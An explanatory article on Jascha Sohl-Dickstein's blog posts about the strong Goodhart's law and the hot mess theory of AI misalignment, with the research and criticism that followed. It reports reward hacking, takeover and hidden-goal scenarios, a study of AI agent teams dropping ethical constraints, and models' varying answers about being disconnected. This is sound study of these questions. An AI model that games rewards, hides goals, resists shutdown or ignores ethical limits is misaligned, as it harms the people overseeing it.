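# Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's blog and the hot mess theory of AI misalignment

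## The blog and the strong version of Goodhart's law

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein is a machine-learning researcher who earned his doctorate in 2012 at the Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience in Berkeley. He then worked at Khan Academy, in Surya Ganguli's lab at Stanford and in the Brain group at Google. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, introduced him in a speaker's biography as "most (in)famous for inventing diffusion models". These models, which many image generators use, are neural networks that learn to turn random noise into a picture in small steps. By the time he gave the talk *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days* (2025), he was a research scientist at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

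He also keeps a personal blog for ideas "too weird, incomplete, or off-topic to turn into an academic paper". In April 2026 its feed held four posts. The first, from 6 November 2022, is about Goodhart's law. The second, from March 2023, argues that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. The third, from 10 September 2023, is about the diversity of AI risks, and the last, from 12 February 2024, is *Neural network training makes beautiful fractals*.

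Much of the blog concerns misalignment, in which an AI system behaves in ways its makers or users did not intend. A common cause is optimizing a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal people care about. The November 2022 post *Too much efficiency makes everything worse* is about what happens when people optimize the proxy too well.

### Three phases

The post's running example is an image classifier. The researcher wants it to label a set of test pictures correctly. Training on those pictures would be cheating, so the researcher uses a separate set as a proxy. Accuracy also changes in jumps, which the usual training methods cannot handle, so training lowers a smoother error score as a proxy for accuracy.

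Sohl-Dickstein describes three phases of training on a proxy. At first, performance on both the proxy and the goal improves because the two are similar. Once training has exploited that similarity, performance on the proxy keeps improving but performance on the goal does not. If training continues, performance on the goal often gets worse, and when the goal is measured by an error score, that score can grow without limit.

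The stall in the middle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The usual wording, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Sohl-Dickstein found no established name for the decline that follows, so he proposed "the strong version of Goodhart's law". Under this version, when a measure becomes a target and someone optimizes it effectively, "the thing it is designed to measure will grow worse". He means worse in absolute terms, and much worse than if nobody had optimized anything.

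The strong version of Goodhart's law goes further than overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on the training proxy but stops improving on the real goal. A classifier has overfitted if its training accuracy climbs from 90 to 99 percent while its test accuracy stays at 85 percent. The strong version requires test accuracy to fall, such as to 70 percent.

The strong version of Goodhart's law is also a bigger claim than the optimizer's curse, which is that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose value was overestimated, and so ends up disappointed. Sohl-Dickstein argues that this explains why the gap between proxy and goal grows, but not why the goal gets worse in absolute terms. The algebra supports him, at least in the simplest case, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) worked through in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.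 Suppose the proxy equals the goal plus independent noise, and both the goal and the noise follow normal distributions with the same variance. An option that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 1 point above average on the goal. An option that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is, on average, 2 points above average on the goal, so the gap doubles even though the goal improves.

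He looks for the cause of the decline in the size of the model. He fitted three models, with 4, 10 and 10,000 adjustable parameters, to the same ten data points. The 4-parameter model could not hit every point but approximated them smoothly. The 10,000-parameter model hit all ten and ran smoothly between them. The 10-parameter model also hit all ten, but only by swinging to extreme values elsewhere, so its predictions for new inputs would be terrible. Fitting ten points exactly means solving ten equations. With ten unknowns there is generally only one solution, even if it swings wildly, but with 10,000 unknowns there are infinitely many, and training tends to produce a smooth one.

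He concludes that the worst case is a model whose capacity roughly matches the task. A weaker model makes too little progress on the proxy to reach the point where the proxy and the goal diverge. A much stronger model can satisfy the proxy without doing anything extreme elsewhere.

Sohl-Dickstein's experiment is also evidence against his slogan. The models with 10 and 10,000 parameters both fit the training points exactly, but only one of them goes wrong, so effective optimization can't be enough by itself to cause the harm. He grants in a footnote that the general statement "glosses over a lot of variation" between model sizes, but he still holds that improvement followed by decline is the broad pattern.

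### Remedies for schools, courts and markets

The post extends this idea to society more broadly. Schools that focus on standardized tests teach pupils to answer test questions at the expense of the skills the tests were meant to measure. Cash bonuses for each publication lead to incorrect or trivial papers and research paper mills. Access to nutrient-rich food, a proxy for a healthy population, leads to an obesity epidemic.

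Sohl-Dickstein calls such examples "possibly facile" and offers no data showing a rise and fall in any of them. The first two also involve a different mechanism from the toy experiment. Teachers, for example, know what the test rewards and change their behaviour accordingly, which data points don't do. It is also unclear what would correspond to the number of parameters in a school system, so the capacity explanation doesn't obviously apply. He judges the analogy by whether the remedies transfer, and lists six of them.

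| Remedy | In machine learning | Some of his suggestions for society |
|---|---|---|
| Align the proxy better with the goal | Collect training examples that resemble real use | Change laws, incentives and social norms |
| Penalize extremes (regularization) | Add a cost for large parameters | A small charge for every email; court fees that grow with the square of the number of lawsuits an organization starts |
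| Inject noise | Jitter the inputs, parameters and internal state | Unannounced school tests; admission by weighted lottery |
| Stop early | Halt when the error on a third, separate measure starts to rise | Suspend trading when volatility passes a threshold |
| Restrict capacity | Use a model too small to overfit | Campaign finance limits; a cap on the training compute of any AI system |
| Increase capacity | Use a model so large that fitting the proxy costs the goal nothing | Basic research in clean energy; an end to all privacy, which he calls dystopian |

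In the admissions lottery, a school ranks its applicants and makes offers at random, with chances proportional to 1/(k + rank), where k is roughly the number of top-tier candidates. With k = 10, the applicants ranked 1, 10 and 100 get weights of 1/11, 1/20 and 1/110. The first is ten times as likely as the hundredth to get an offer, but less than twice as likely as the tenth.

The lottery's main effect is to reduce the reward for polishing an application. Under a strict cutoff at ten places, moving from rank 11 to rank 10 turns certain rejection into certain admission, whereas under the lottery it raises the applicant's weight by 5 percent. A considerable drawback is that, in a field of 100 applicants, the first offer goes to someone in the top ten only about 28 percent of the time, and to someone in the bottom half about 26 percent of the time. Sohl-Dickstein counts the occasional long shot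 as a benefit because such a candidate may succeed in an unconventional way, though a medical school might disagree.

Sohl-Dickstein considers early stopping machine learning's most effective tool against catastrophic overfitting. It depends on a third measure, which nobody is optimizing, to show when to stop. Several of the social versions he proposes lack such a measure. For example, a press blackout in the 48 hours before an election ends the contest on a fixed schedule, whether or not voters' judgment has begun to suffer.

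He concedes that the last remedy works "surprisingly well" in machine learning, where very large models often avoid the effect entirely. But he calls it "a terrible idea" to fix institutions by blindly making them better at pursuing misaligned goals.

### When the goal actually falls

Gao and colleagues had measured the effect in language models a month before the post. They called it "overoptimization", and Sohl-Dickstein later added a note approving of the term. Developers often tune a language model against a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its comparisons of pairs of answers, and then optimized against the proxies. The true ("gold") reward, as measured by the large model, first rose and then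 fell.

One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, which takes the answer with the highest proxy score out of n written by the language model. The gold reward followed R = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far the model's output has moved from where it started) and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, twice as far out. Between those points, more optimization lowers the gold reward but still leaves it higher than with no optimization. This is milder than the strong version as Sohl-Dickstein words it.

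Larger reward models and more preference data reduced the problem. The size of the language model being optimized hardly mattered. Gold reward peaked at almost the same distance for the versions with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. Only two sizes were compared, but the result suggests that the quality of the proxy mattered more here than the capacity of the model optimizing it.

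Independent, normally distributed noise cannot make the goal fall, so the errors in these proxies must have taken some other form. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) emphasize the tails of the error distribution, meaning how often the measure and the goal differ by very large amounts. In one of their cases, the goal has an upper limit and the errors follow an exponential distribution. The goal then rises to a plateau, which they call weak Goodhart. In what they call strong Goodhart, the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. The measure and the goal then become negatively correlated among the top scorers, and selecting harder on the measure lowers the goal.

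They also suggest how selective one can safely be when errors have thick tails. If ρ is the overall correlation between measure and goal, choosing a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. Even a correlation of 0.99 supports picking only the top 14 percent, and picking the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

All this assumes that the size of the error is independent of the goal's value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped this assumption and found that the outcome is quite sensitive to it. When goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the proxy becomes almost uninformative among the top options but the goal keeps rising, which they call benign. In another of their examples, large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, and optimization drives the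 goal towards its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the same tail argument to general-purpose AI, where heavy optimization increasingly selects models for the discrepancy between proxy and goal, and the true goal shrinks in comparison.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that, under common conditions, the true reward in best-of-n sampling changes direction at most once as n grows. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call their theorem the inevitability of reward hacking (scoring well on a signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure), although it allows steady improvement. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simpler exception. A proxy that is wrong by the same constant everywhere still ranks every answer correctly,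 so no amount of selection on it can lower the true reward.

Experiments from 2026 show more than one of these patterns. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as the number of candidate answers grew, while accuracy under a more pessimistic selection rule kept improving. *Better Call Reward* trained a model for legal reasoning on a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legalese. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. This is at most the ordinary law, since the true reward never got worse, though it never improved at first either.

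How far one can optimize a proxy depends on the data used to build it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of two quantities: the logarithm of the number of human comparisons behind the proxy, and the divergence allowed from the original model. Their experiments ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Taken at face value, the formula implies that this 500-fold increase raises the achievable gain by only about 40 percent.

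Their theory also shows that the decline can be avoided if the proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the data, as it is in their proofs. The expected true reward then always equals the expected proxy reward, so optimizing the proxy harder may achieve nothing, but it doesn't lower the true reward on average. The strong version of Goodhart's law requires a proxy that is too optimistic about the options that optimization favours.

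At Sohl-Dickstein's 2025 talk, an audience member asked whether AI models might be doing well on benchmarks that fail to capture what people care about. He found this hard to rule out entirely but doubted it, partly on "vibes" and partly because the rapid progress was not specific to any one benchmark.

Sohl-Dickstein was more worried about AI systems as optimizers. He wrote in 2022 that the strong version underlay most of his personal fears about AI, and warned that greater capacity might not be reassuring, since a sufficiently strong system might be limited only by the laws of physics. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a mathematical model of this worry. According to the paper, most known reward hacking is benign. The model concerns an agent that knows its environment and maximizes a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. Under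 the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable agent of this kind tends to produce worse results than an agent that knew nothing, which is close to Sohl-Dickstein's "worse than if you had done nothing". Writing a safe objective would take an impractical amount of information about what people want, but limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and also yields valuable outcomes.

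This favours the fifth remedy over the sixth, and it seems to contradict the result with the 10,000-parameter curve. In that toy experiment, though, the extra capacity gave training more ways to fit ten points, and training produced a gentle curve. Marklund and colleagues' agent uses extra capacity to reach more outcomes, and it picks whichever scores highest, however strange. The danger in their model comes from extraordinary competence at a wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein set out to question that picture in his next post, on the incoherence of intelligent agents.

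## The argument that smarter agents are less coherent, and the survey behind it

The March 2023 post takes on a well-known argument that advanced AI threatens human existence. Sohl-Dickstein summarizes it in four steps:

1. AI researchers build machines as intelligent as the smartest humans.
2. With further improvement, by people or by the machines themselves, the machines become superintelligent, meaning much more intelligent than any human or human institution.
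3. Superintelligent machines are extremely effective at achieving whatever goal their programming or training gave them.
4. If that goal differs even slightly from human values, the outcome is disastrous.

In the standard example, the owner of a paperclip company tells a powerful AI to maximize production, and it overthrows governments and covers the Earth with paperclip factories. Seizing power is a useful step towards many goals, including making paperclips.

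Sohl-Dickstein disputes the third step. A machine could outthink everyone and still have no stable goal. He uses "coherence" to mean how well an entity's behaviour can be explained as the pursuit of one consistent set of goals, and "supercoherence" to mean behaviour much more coherent than that of any human or human institution. The argument assumes that a superintelligent machine will also be supercoherent. He proposes instead that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, and calls this the hot mess theory. Such an AI would still be misaligned, but he expects the harm to resemble industrial accidents or misinformation more than a takeover.

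### His reasons

Sohl-Dickstein starts with humans, who seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet but have conflicting, changing goals and often sabotage themselves. He also isn't sure that smarter people are more consistent than others. This is a fair observation about humans, but machines may differ. In the LessWrong discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a commenter pointed out that hormones constantly adjust human motivation and that evolved creatures are hard to re-engineer. A superintelligence would be an engineered system and could use its intelligence to make itself more coherent. Sohl-Dickstein accepts that this might happen above some level of intelligence. He would treat it as a warning sign if intelligence and coherence ever started rising together.

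His second reason is the behaviour of language models. When a model did something unexpected in 2023, the behaviour was poorly conceived and depended on details such as the phrasing of the prompt or the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. The model was almost never pursuing a clear goal of its own instead of following its instructions. Later research has confirmed this sensitivity to details. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that models with identical accuracy can disagree on 70 percent of individual predictions when only the seed differs, and that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can lower accuracy by up to 12 percent. But the hot mess theory holds that incoherence increases with intelligence, and sensitivity at one level of intelligence doesn't show that. Developers are also working hard to make models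 stay on course through longer tasks.

More generally, he argues that complex systems are harder to control than simple ones. Acting only to pursue one well-defined goal is a very strong constraint, and it should become harder to satisfy as a system grows more intelligent and hence more complex. Hägele and colleagues give a mathematical version of this argument. Among all dynamical systems (systems whose state changes over time according to some rule), those that optimize a fixed objective have measure zero, which roughly means that a system picked at random would almost certainly not be one. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique posted on LessWrong in 2026, counters with a reply, written by the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, that systems that produce grammatical English also have measure zero, yet language models plainly produce it. Developers train systems, at great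 expense, to complete difficult tasks rather than picking them at random.

Sohl-Dickstein adds in a footnote that training doesn't automatically make a model coherent. People train a language model to predict text, then use it for almost everything else. Reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its actions, usually has no fixed objective even during training. The data often come from an outdated version of the model, and several networks learn at once, such as an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates how good they are. Each changes what the other has to learn, so training may not move steadily towards any single target.

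This shows that coherence isn't guaranteed, but not that it falls as intelligence rises. The post even contains something of a counterexample in living creatures. Sohl-Dickstein suggests they may owe their relatively high coherence to evolution, which lets an increase in intelligence persist only if it helps the animal survive and reproduce. Yet he notes that evolution doesn't optimize a fixed objective, since sexual selection can produce traits like the peacock's tail that leave a species worse off overall. If evolution can produce fairly coherent animals anyway, reinforcement learning might produce fairly coherent machines. One commenter on LessWrong expected market competition to push in that direction, because incoherent AI systems would lose out to coherent ones.

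Sohl-Dickstein finds it reassuring that incoherence is unlikely to come as a surprise. A supercoherent AI with a subtly wrong goal might cooperate until that goal conflicts with human interests, whereas incoherence, he says, would be obvious at every stage of development. This is plausible for the general tendency, since anyone who runs a model repeatedly can see it contradict itself. But a particular accident could still come as a surprise, because developers can know that a system is erratic without knowing which rare situation will make it do something terrible. Visible incoherence also doesn't rule out a hidden goal. Kraus (2023), in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, objected that a clever enough supercoherent system could pretend to be less coherent.

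### Sorting 60 entities

Intelligence and coherence have no agreed measures. Sohl-Dickstein reasoned that the argument he was testing relies on these same vague terms, so he could test it by asking people to apply them. He recruited 14 people he knew. All of them had a PhD or were working towards one, and all had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both.

He asked four of them, by email or chat, to write one list each: well-known machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five people sorted the resulting 60 entities by intelligence, and six sorted them by coherence. The person who listed the organisms also sorted by intelligence, so 14 people took part, but Hägele and colleagues count 15 subjects in an appendix that restates the design.

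The intelligence raters answered the question "How intelligent is this entity?" He told them that this meant capability and was "explicitly not about competence", so they should try to ignore how well the entity used its intelligence. The coherence raters received what he described as one question in three wordings:

- how well the entity's behaviour can "be explained as trying to optimize a single fixed utility function" (a function that gives every outcome a score);
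- how well its behaviour fits "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals";
- how far it is "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

For machine-learning models, he asked them to consider how the model behaves in use and to ignore its training.

To reduce bias, he withheld his hypothesis from the subjects, let them choose the entities, and shuffled the list separately for each rater. Nobody rated both qualities, so no rater could think about how the two were related. He then averaged each entity's rank across the raters and calculated the standard error, which indicates how uncertain the average is. The list of humans included fictional characters, which he had agreed in advance to analyse separately, but their rankings were too noisy to interpret.

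The results fitted the hot mess theory in all three groups he plotted: living creatures (including humans), institutions and machine-learning models. In each group, the entities that one set of raters considered more intelligent tended to be rated less coherent by the other set. Kraus described the relationship as strong for creatures and models and moderate for institutions.

The post has no separate chart for humans. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion looked at the humans alone and found little support for the theory. This isn't strong evidence against it, because the person who listed the humans was uncomfortable naming anyone unusually unintelligent. The list therefore ran only from about average intelligence upwards, and a trend is harder to see over a narrow range. But Sohl-Dickstein's remark about smarter people still lacks support from his own data.

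Comparisons between categories are less reliable, as Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges. One rater put every organization above every individual human in intelligence, because organizations consist of humans and the rater saw no other way to compare them. Sohl-Dickstein reports that machine-learning models ranked as far less coherent than living creatures of the same estimated intelligence. However, a LessWrong commenter read the combined chart as placing every AI model below everything else in intelligence, including an ant and an oak tree. Only two of the five raters had ranked the language model GPT-3 above the oak tree. If the commenter is right, the chart had no creatures of the same estimated intelligence to compare the models with, and Sohl-Dickstein's claim is an extrapolation.

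The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein thinks the trend holds despite this, because the standard errors are smaller than the effect. Random disagreement would indeed tend to blur a trend rather than create one. But small standard errors don't show that the raters were judging the same quality. If six people understood the question differently, their average mixes several qualities, any of which could be responsible for the trend.

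### What the raters may have been judging

A commenter on the 2026 critique argued that the three wordings describe different properties. Mentioning a utility function or a consistent set of goals suggests an entity that wants something specific and easy to state. The "hot mess" wording suggests an entity whose parts work against each other, such as a person who repeatedly makes and abandons the same commitment. An agent with many complicated aims might pursue all of them skilfully and never undermine itself. Raters would place it near the bottom for coherence if they were looking for a single goal, but near the top if they were looking for self-sabotage. The survey result might then mean only that intelligent entities want more things, which would be unsurprising.

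Some raters may also have judged simpler behaviour to be more coherent. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree won't pull the lever when it is thirsty, so it hardly pursues water with determination, but its behaviour is easy to summarize and therefore seems coherent. A rat would do far more to get a drink, but its behaviour is harder to summarize. Similarly, Lauro Langosco noted that a ball rolling downhill is easy to describe as minimizing its potential energy.

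Sohl-Dickstein himself raises a related possibility, that people may call behaviour incoherent when they don't understand the reasons for it. Crows might be just as coherent as sea anemones, but they do more things that humans can't explain. This would be a serious problem for the theory's main application. A superintelligent machine's plans would presumably be harder to follow than a crow's, so human judges would call the machine a hot mess even if it were supercoherent.

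The choice of entities could also have produced part of the trend. A LessWrong commenter suggested that institutions become notable by being intelligent or by being coherent, so those that are neither never make the list. Among the listed institutions, low coherence would then tend to go with high intelligence, even if the two are unrelated among institutions in general. The same could apply to the models and the humans, since Sohl-Dickstein asked for well-known ones. This explanation doesn't fit the animals and plants well.

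Nothing on the list was superintelligent. Another commenter expected coherence to increase only at fairly high levels of intelligence, where an agent can recognize that acting consistently would help it achieve its goals. The commenter admitted disliking this position because it meant that no experiment possible at the time could settle the matter. Sohl-Dickstein complains that the whole field's fears rest on long written arguments that no experiment can prove wrong, and this position is an example of that problem.

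He presented the survey as a pilot with suggestive results. Hägele and colleagues later reprinted it beside their experiments, reversed the coherence ranks and labelled them "error-incoherence". Elsewhere in their paper, that term means the share of a model's error that comes from differences between repeated attempts, which none of the raters had assessed. The 2026 critique called it "unserious" to present the survey as a separate line of evidence. Anthropic was more careful in its summary of the research, writing that smarter entities are "subjectively judged" to behave less coherently.

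### Less coherent but more powerful

The economics blog Marginal Revolution linked to the post within the month, in *Are smarter entities more coherent?* (2023), and called it "speculative but interesting". Several readers on LessWrong argued that the result would offer little reassurance even if true.

Sohl-Dickstein recognizes this difficulty and suggests that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction of it that the entity applies coherently. As a hypothetical example, an agent with a capability of 10 and a coherent fraction of 0.9 has an effective capability of 9, while an agent with a capability of 100 and a coherent fraction of 0.3 has an effective capability of 30. The second agent is much less coherent but over three times as effective. It would be less effective than the first only if its coherent fraction fell below 0.09.

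The survey can't show which of these effects is larger. Ranks give the order of the entities but not the distances between them, so they don't show how fast coherence falls as intelligence grows. Sohl-Dickstein also told the intelligence raters to disregard how effectively an entity uses its abilities, which matters most for the danger it poses. He recommends measuring effective capability directly.

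The pseudonymous writer gwern made the most detailed objection, by rewriting the post's introduction from the point of view of an amoeba. The amoeba reasons that humans are less coherent than amoebas, so they are unlikely to pursue a misaligned goal with superamoeba competence. Yet people kill amoebas all the time with soap and bleach, mostly without noticing. The US Congress ranked near the bottom of the survey for coherence, and it still passes laws that bind everyone who took part. gwern argued that anyone reassured by incoherence would have to show that it grows fast enough to offset the growth in power, and that existing estimates of an AI's power don't already account for it. For instance, a model's score on a test of long tasks already reflects its failed attempts.

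Gwern attributes to Sohl-Dickstein the premise that only a more coherent agent can harm a weaker one. That overstates his position, since he expects incoherent AI to cause accidents. But he does conclude that incoherence makes AI less of a threat to human existence, and the amoeba example is a good reply to that. Most amoebas die as a side effect of something else, so an accident-prone superintelligence could be just as deadly to humans.

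Other readers questioned whether the original fear requires supercoherence. One LessWrong commenter wrote that human levels of coherence would be enough for AI to kill people or take control from them. Another proposed replacing "intelligence" in the classic arguments with "general competence", defined as intelligence times coherence, and thought the arguments would then survive the objection. The same commenter denied that most work on AI risk assumes machines will be less of a mess than humans, and complained that the post ignored many pages of existing debate. Sohl-Dickstein does cite one such discussion in a footnote, by the researcher Katja Grace. Kraus imagined giving Congress the power to achieve almost anything it wanted, and expected it to seek resources and influence effectively despite its inconsistency. He also reports that Sohl-Dickstein later called losing control of a collection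 of hot messes a worryingly plausible risk.

Given these objections, the hot mess theory casts doubt on a narrower set of scenarios. An AI would need considerable consistency to hide one goal for years while carrying out a secret plan, so evidence that capable systems lack it would make that scenario less likely. The same evidence would be much weaker against the possibility of a powerful system causing great harm while pursuing several conflicting aims.

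### Organizations of AI agents

After the survey, Sohl-Dickstein wondered whether organizations might be more coherent than individuals. Their internal rules may direct many people towards a goal more consistently than one person could alone. If so, he wrote, AI researchers might do better to build frameworks in which many models work together than to make each model more powerful.

He later helped study such groups. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared how single AI agents and teams built from the same model performed on 12 tasks. In ten tasks, an AI consultancy had to write a business proposal. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies, such as a bank whose lending was discriminatory. Agents playing managers, specialists and interns emailed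 one another and produced a joint proposal. AI judges scored it for business value and for adherence to principles drawn from the constitution that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. In the other two tasks, teams wrote software. One of these tasks was to build a news recommender that maximized views, using data in which misinformation attracted more views.

On average, the organizations did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on the 1-to-7 ethics scale. About 22 percent of that lead came from single agents refusing more often, since a refusal gets a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the lead was still 2.27 points. On a task about increasing painkiller sales, for example, single agents that produced a proposal averaged 5.16 on ethics, and organizations averaged 3.42. People who rated 74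 of the proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them found the same gap.

Shen and colleagues trace the gap to how the work was divided. Agents concentrated on their own part of a task and lost sight of ethical constraints on the whole. When one refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. Having agents review the work did not close the gap. The researchers don't claim that every model behaves this way. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that such studies don't establish that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

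Whether these organizations were more coherent depends on the wording of the survey question. Their behaviour was easier to explain as the pursuit of a single goal, profit. But they were also more of a hot mess, because their parts failed to pass on constraints that a single agent was more likely to respect. Either way, organizing the agents made them more effective and less safe, which counts against his 2023 suggestion.

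Shen and colleagues didn't measure coherence itself, but Sohl-Dickstein had proposed ways to do so at the end of his post. For an animal or an organization, one could estimate how much of a scarce resource, such as food or money, it spends on activities that don't serve its survival, reproduction or mission. This requires some awkward decisions, such as whether an animal's play counts as learning to survive. Machines are easier to study. Training compute or parameter count could stand in for intelligence, and coherence could be measured by how stable a model's performance remains when the wording of a task or the random seed changes. Sohl-Dickstein had already restated the hot mess theory in terms of bias and variance in a footnote, and Hägele and colleagues based their experiments on that version.

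## The 2026 test on language models

Hägele and colleagues tested whether language models tend to fail in the same way every time. They did the work in the summer of 2025 as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, with Sohl-Dickstein as a co-author. They reasoned that a model pursuing a wrong goal should repeatedly produce the same unwanted outcome, whereas the outcomes of a hot mess should vary between attempts.

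### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Statisticians divide a model's error into two parts. Bias comes from the model's average answer being wrong, and variance comes from its answers differing between attempts. Traditionally, researchers estimate them by training the same kind of model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead took one trained model and ran it repeatedly on the same question. They then calculated:

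- error = bias² + variance
- error-incoherence = variance / error

The test's score for a set of questions is the total variance divided by the total error. A score of 0 means the model's errors are entirely consistent, and a score of 1 means they come entirely from variance.

For a question with four options where A is correct, the correct answer can be written as (1, 0, 0, 0). A model that always answers B gives (0, 1, 0, 0), so its squared error is 1² + 1² = 2, all of it from bias. A model that answers A 40 percent of the time and B, C and D 20 percent each has an average answer of (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), so its bias² is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48. It is wrong 60 percent of the time, with a squared error of 2 each time, so its average squared error is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and its variance is 1.2 − 0.48 = 0.72.

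| How the model answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses evenly among all four | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A 40%, the others 20% each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The last model gives the same answer every time it is wrong, yet its error-incoherence is much higher than that of the model that guesses blindly. This is because a wrong answer counts as inconsistent if the model usually gets the question right, even when all its wrong answers are identical. If a model's wrong answers to a question are all the same, its error-incoherence on that question equals its accuracy.

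The paper's main measure replaces squared error with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalizes a model heavily for giving the correct answer almost no probability. This changes the numbers, but the last model still scores close to 1. Hägele and colleagues found the same general trends with both measures. They also assumed that the answer keys contained no mistakes, so if a key is wrong and a model consistently gives the true answer, the calculation counts that as bias.

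### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

The main experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models, all of which can reason at length before answering. These models were current in mid-2025, but newer ones have since surpassed them.

The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at every question. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they used ten prompts per question, each with a different set of worked examples, and took three answers from each prompt. They let the Anthropic and OpenAI models assign a probability to every option, so that an uncertain model did not have to pick a letter at random.

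They also used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Each model attempted every problem 30 times, and automatic tests checked its code. For a single test, error-incoherence equals the share of attempts that pass. Over many tests, it is roughly the chance that a failure would disappear if the model tried again. It doesn't show what the failed attempts have in common. For example, an agent that sabotaged its code in the same way in one attempt out of ten, and passed the other nine, would score 0.9.

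Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long each model reasoned about them on average, and the coding problems by how many actions it took. The longer the reasoning or the series of actions, the larger the share of error that came from variance. This held across models and types of task, though the size of the effect differed. On the coding problems, o3-mini started with the lowest error-incoherence but had the steepest rise.

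Safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected, gave a similar but noisier result. When the researchers removed the answer options, they had no fixed target for measuring bias, so they converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how widely the answers were spread. The spread generally grew with reasoning length. In one of the most extreme multiple-choice cases, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about disconnection in almost every attempt. It is hard to argue that such a model has a firm goal of staying on, but its inconsistency might not reassure someone who had to switch it off.

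One commenter on LessWrong thought the result trivial, because models make more mistakes on harder problems and mistakes are variance. But mistakes can also be bias, for instance when a tricky question leads a model to the same wrong answer every time. The result is informative because bias didn't come to dominate the errors on the harder questions.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could still explain the result. To control for it, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half by reasoning length. The longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence, even though accuracy was nearly the same. Splitting the coding attempts by number of actions gave the same pattern.

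Another LessWrong critic pointed out that this doesn't show that the models are becoming erratic. A long argument may justify more of the available options than a short one, whoever is reasoning, so the difference could come from the questions. It is also possible that models reason longer because they are already confused.

In one experiment, the researchers changed reasoning length directly by raising the reasoning budget, a user setting for how much a model reasons. On GPQA, larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that a larger budget helps models notice and correct their errors. The effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and long attempts, but it suggests that extra reasoning doesn't in itself make a model's errors less consistent. Long reasoning is a good predictor of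 inconsistent errors, but the evidence that it causes them is much weaker.

Averaging several attempts is another way to reduce variance. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. In the 40 percent example above, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 0.72 to 0.18 and error-incoherence from 0.6 to 0.27. This works for exam questions, but not for an agent's irreversible actions, such as deleting a database.

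### Larger models

The hot mess theory is about intelligence, so the experiments on model size test it more directly. Their results are mixed.

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on 5,700 MMLU questions, which they grouped by how long the largest model reasoned. Larger models were more accurate in every group, and on easy questions their remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size because variance fell more slowly than bias, but this trend was noisy. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

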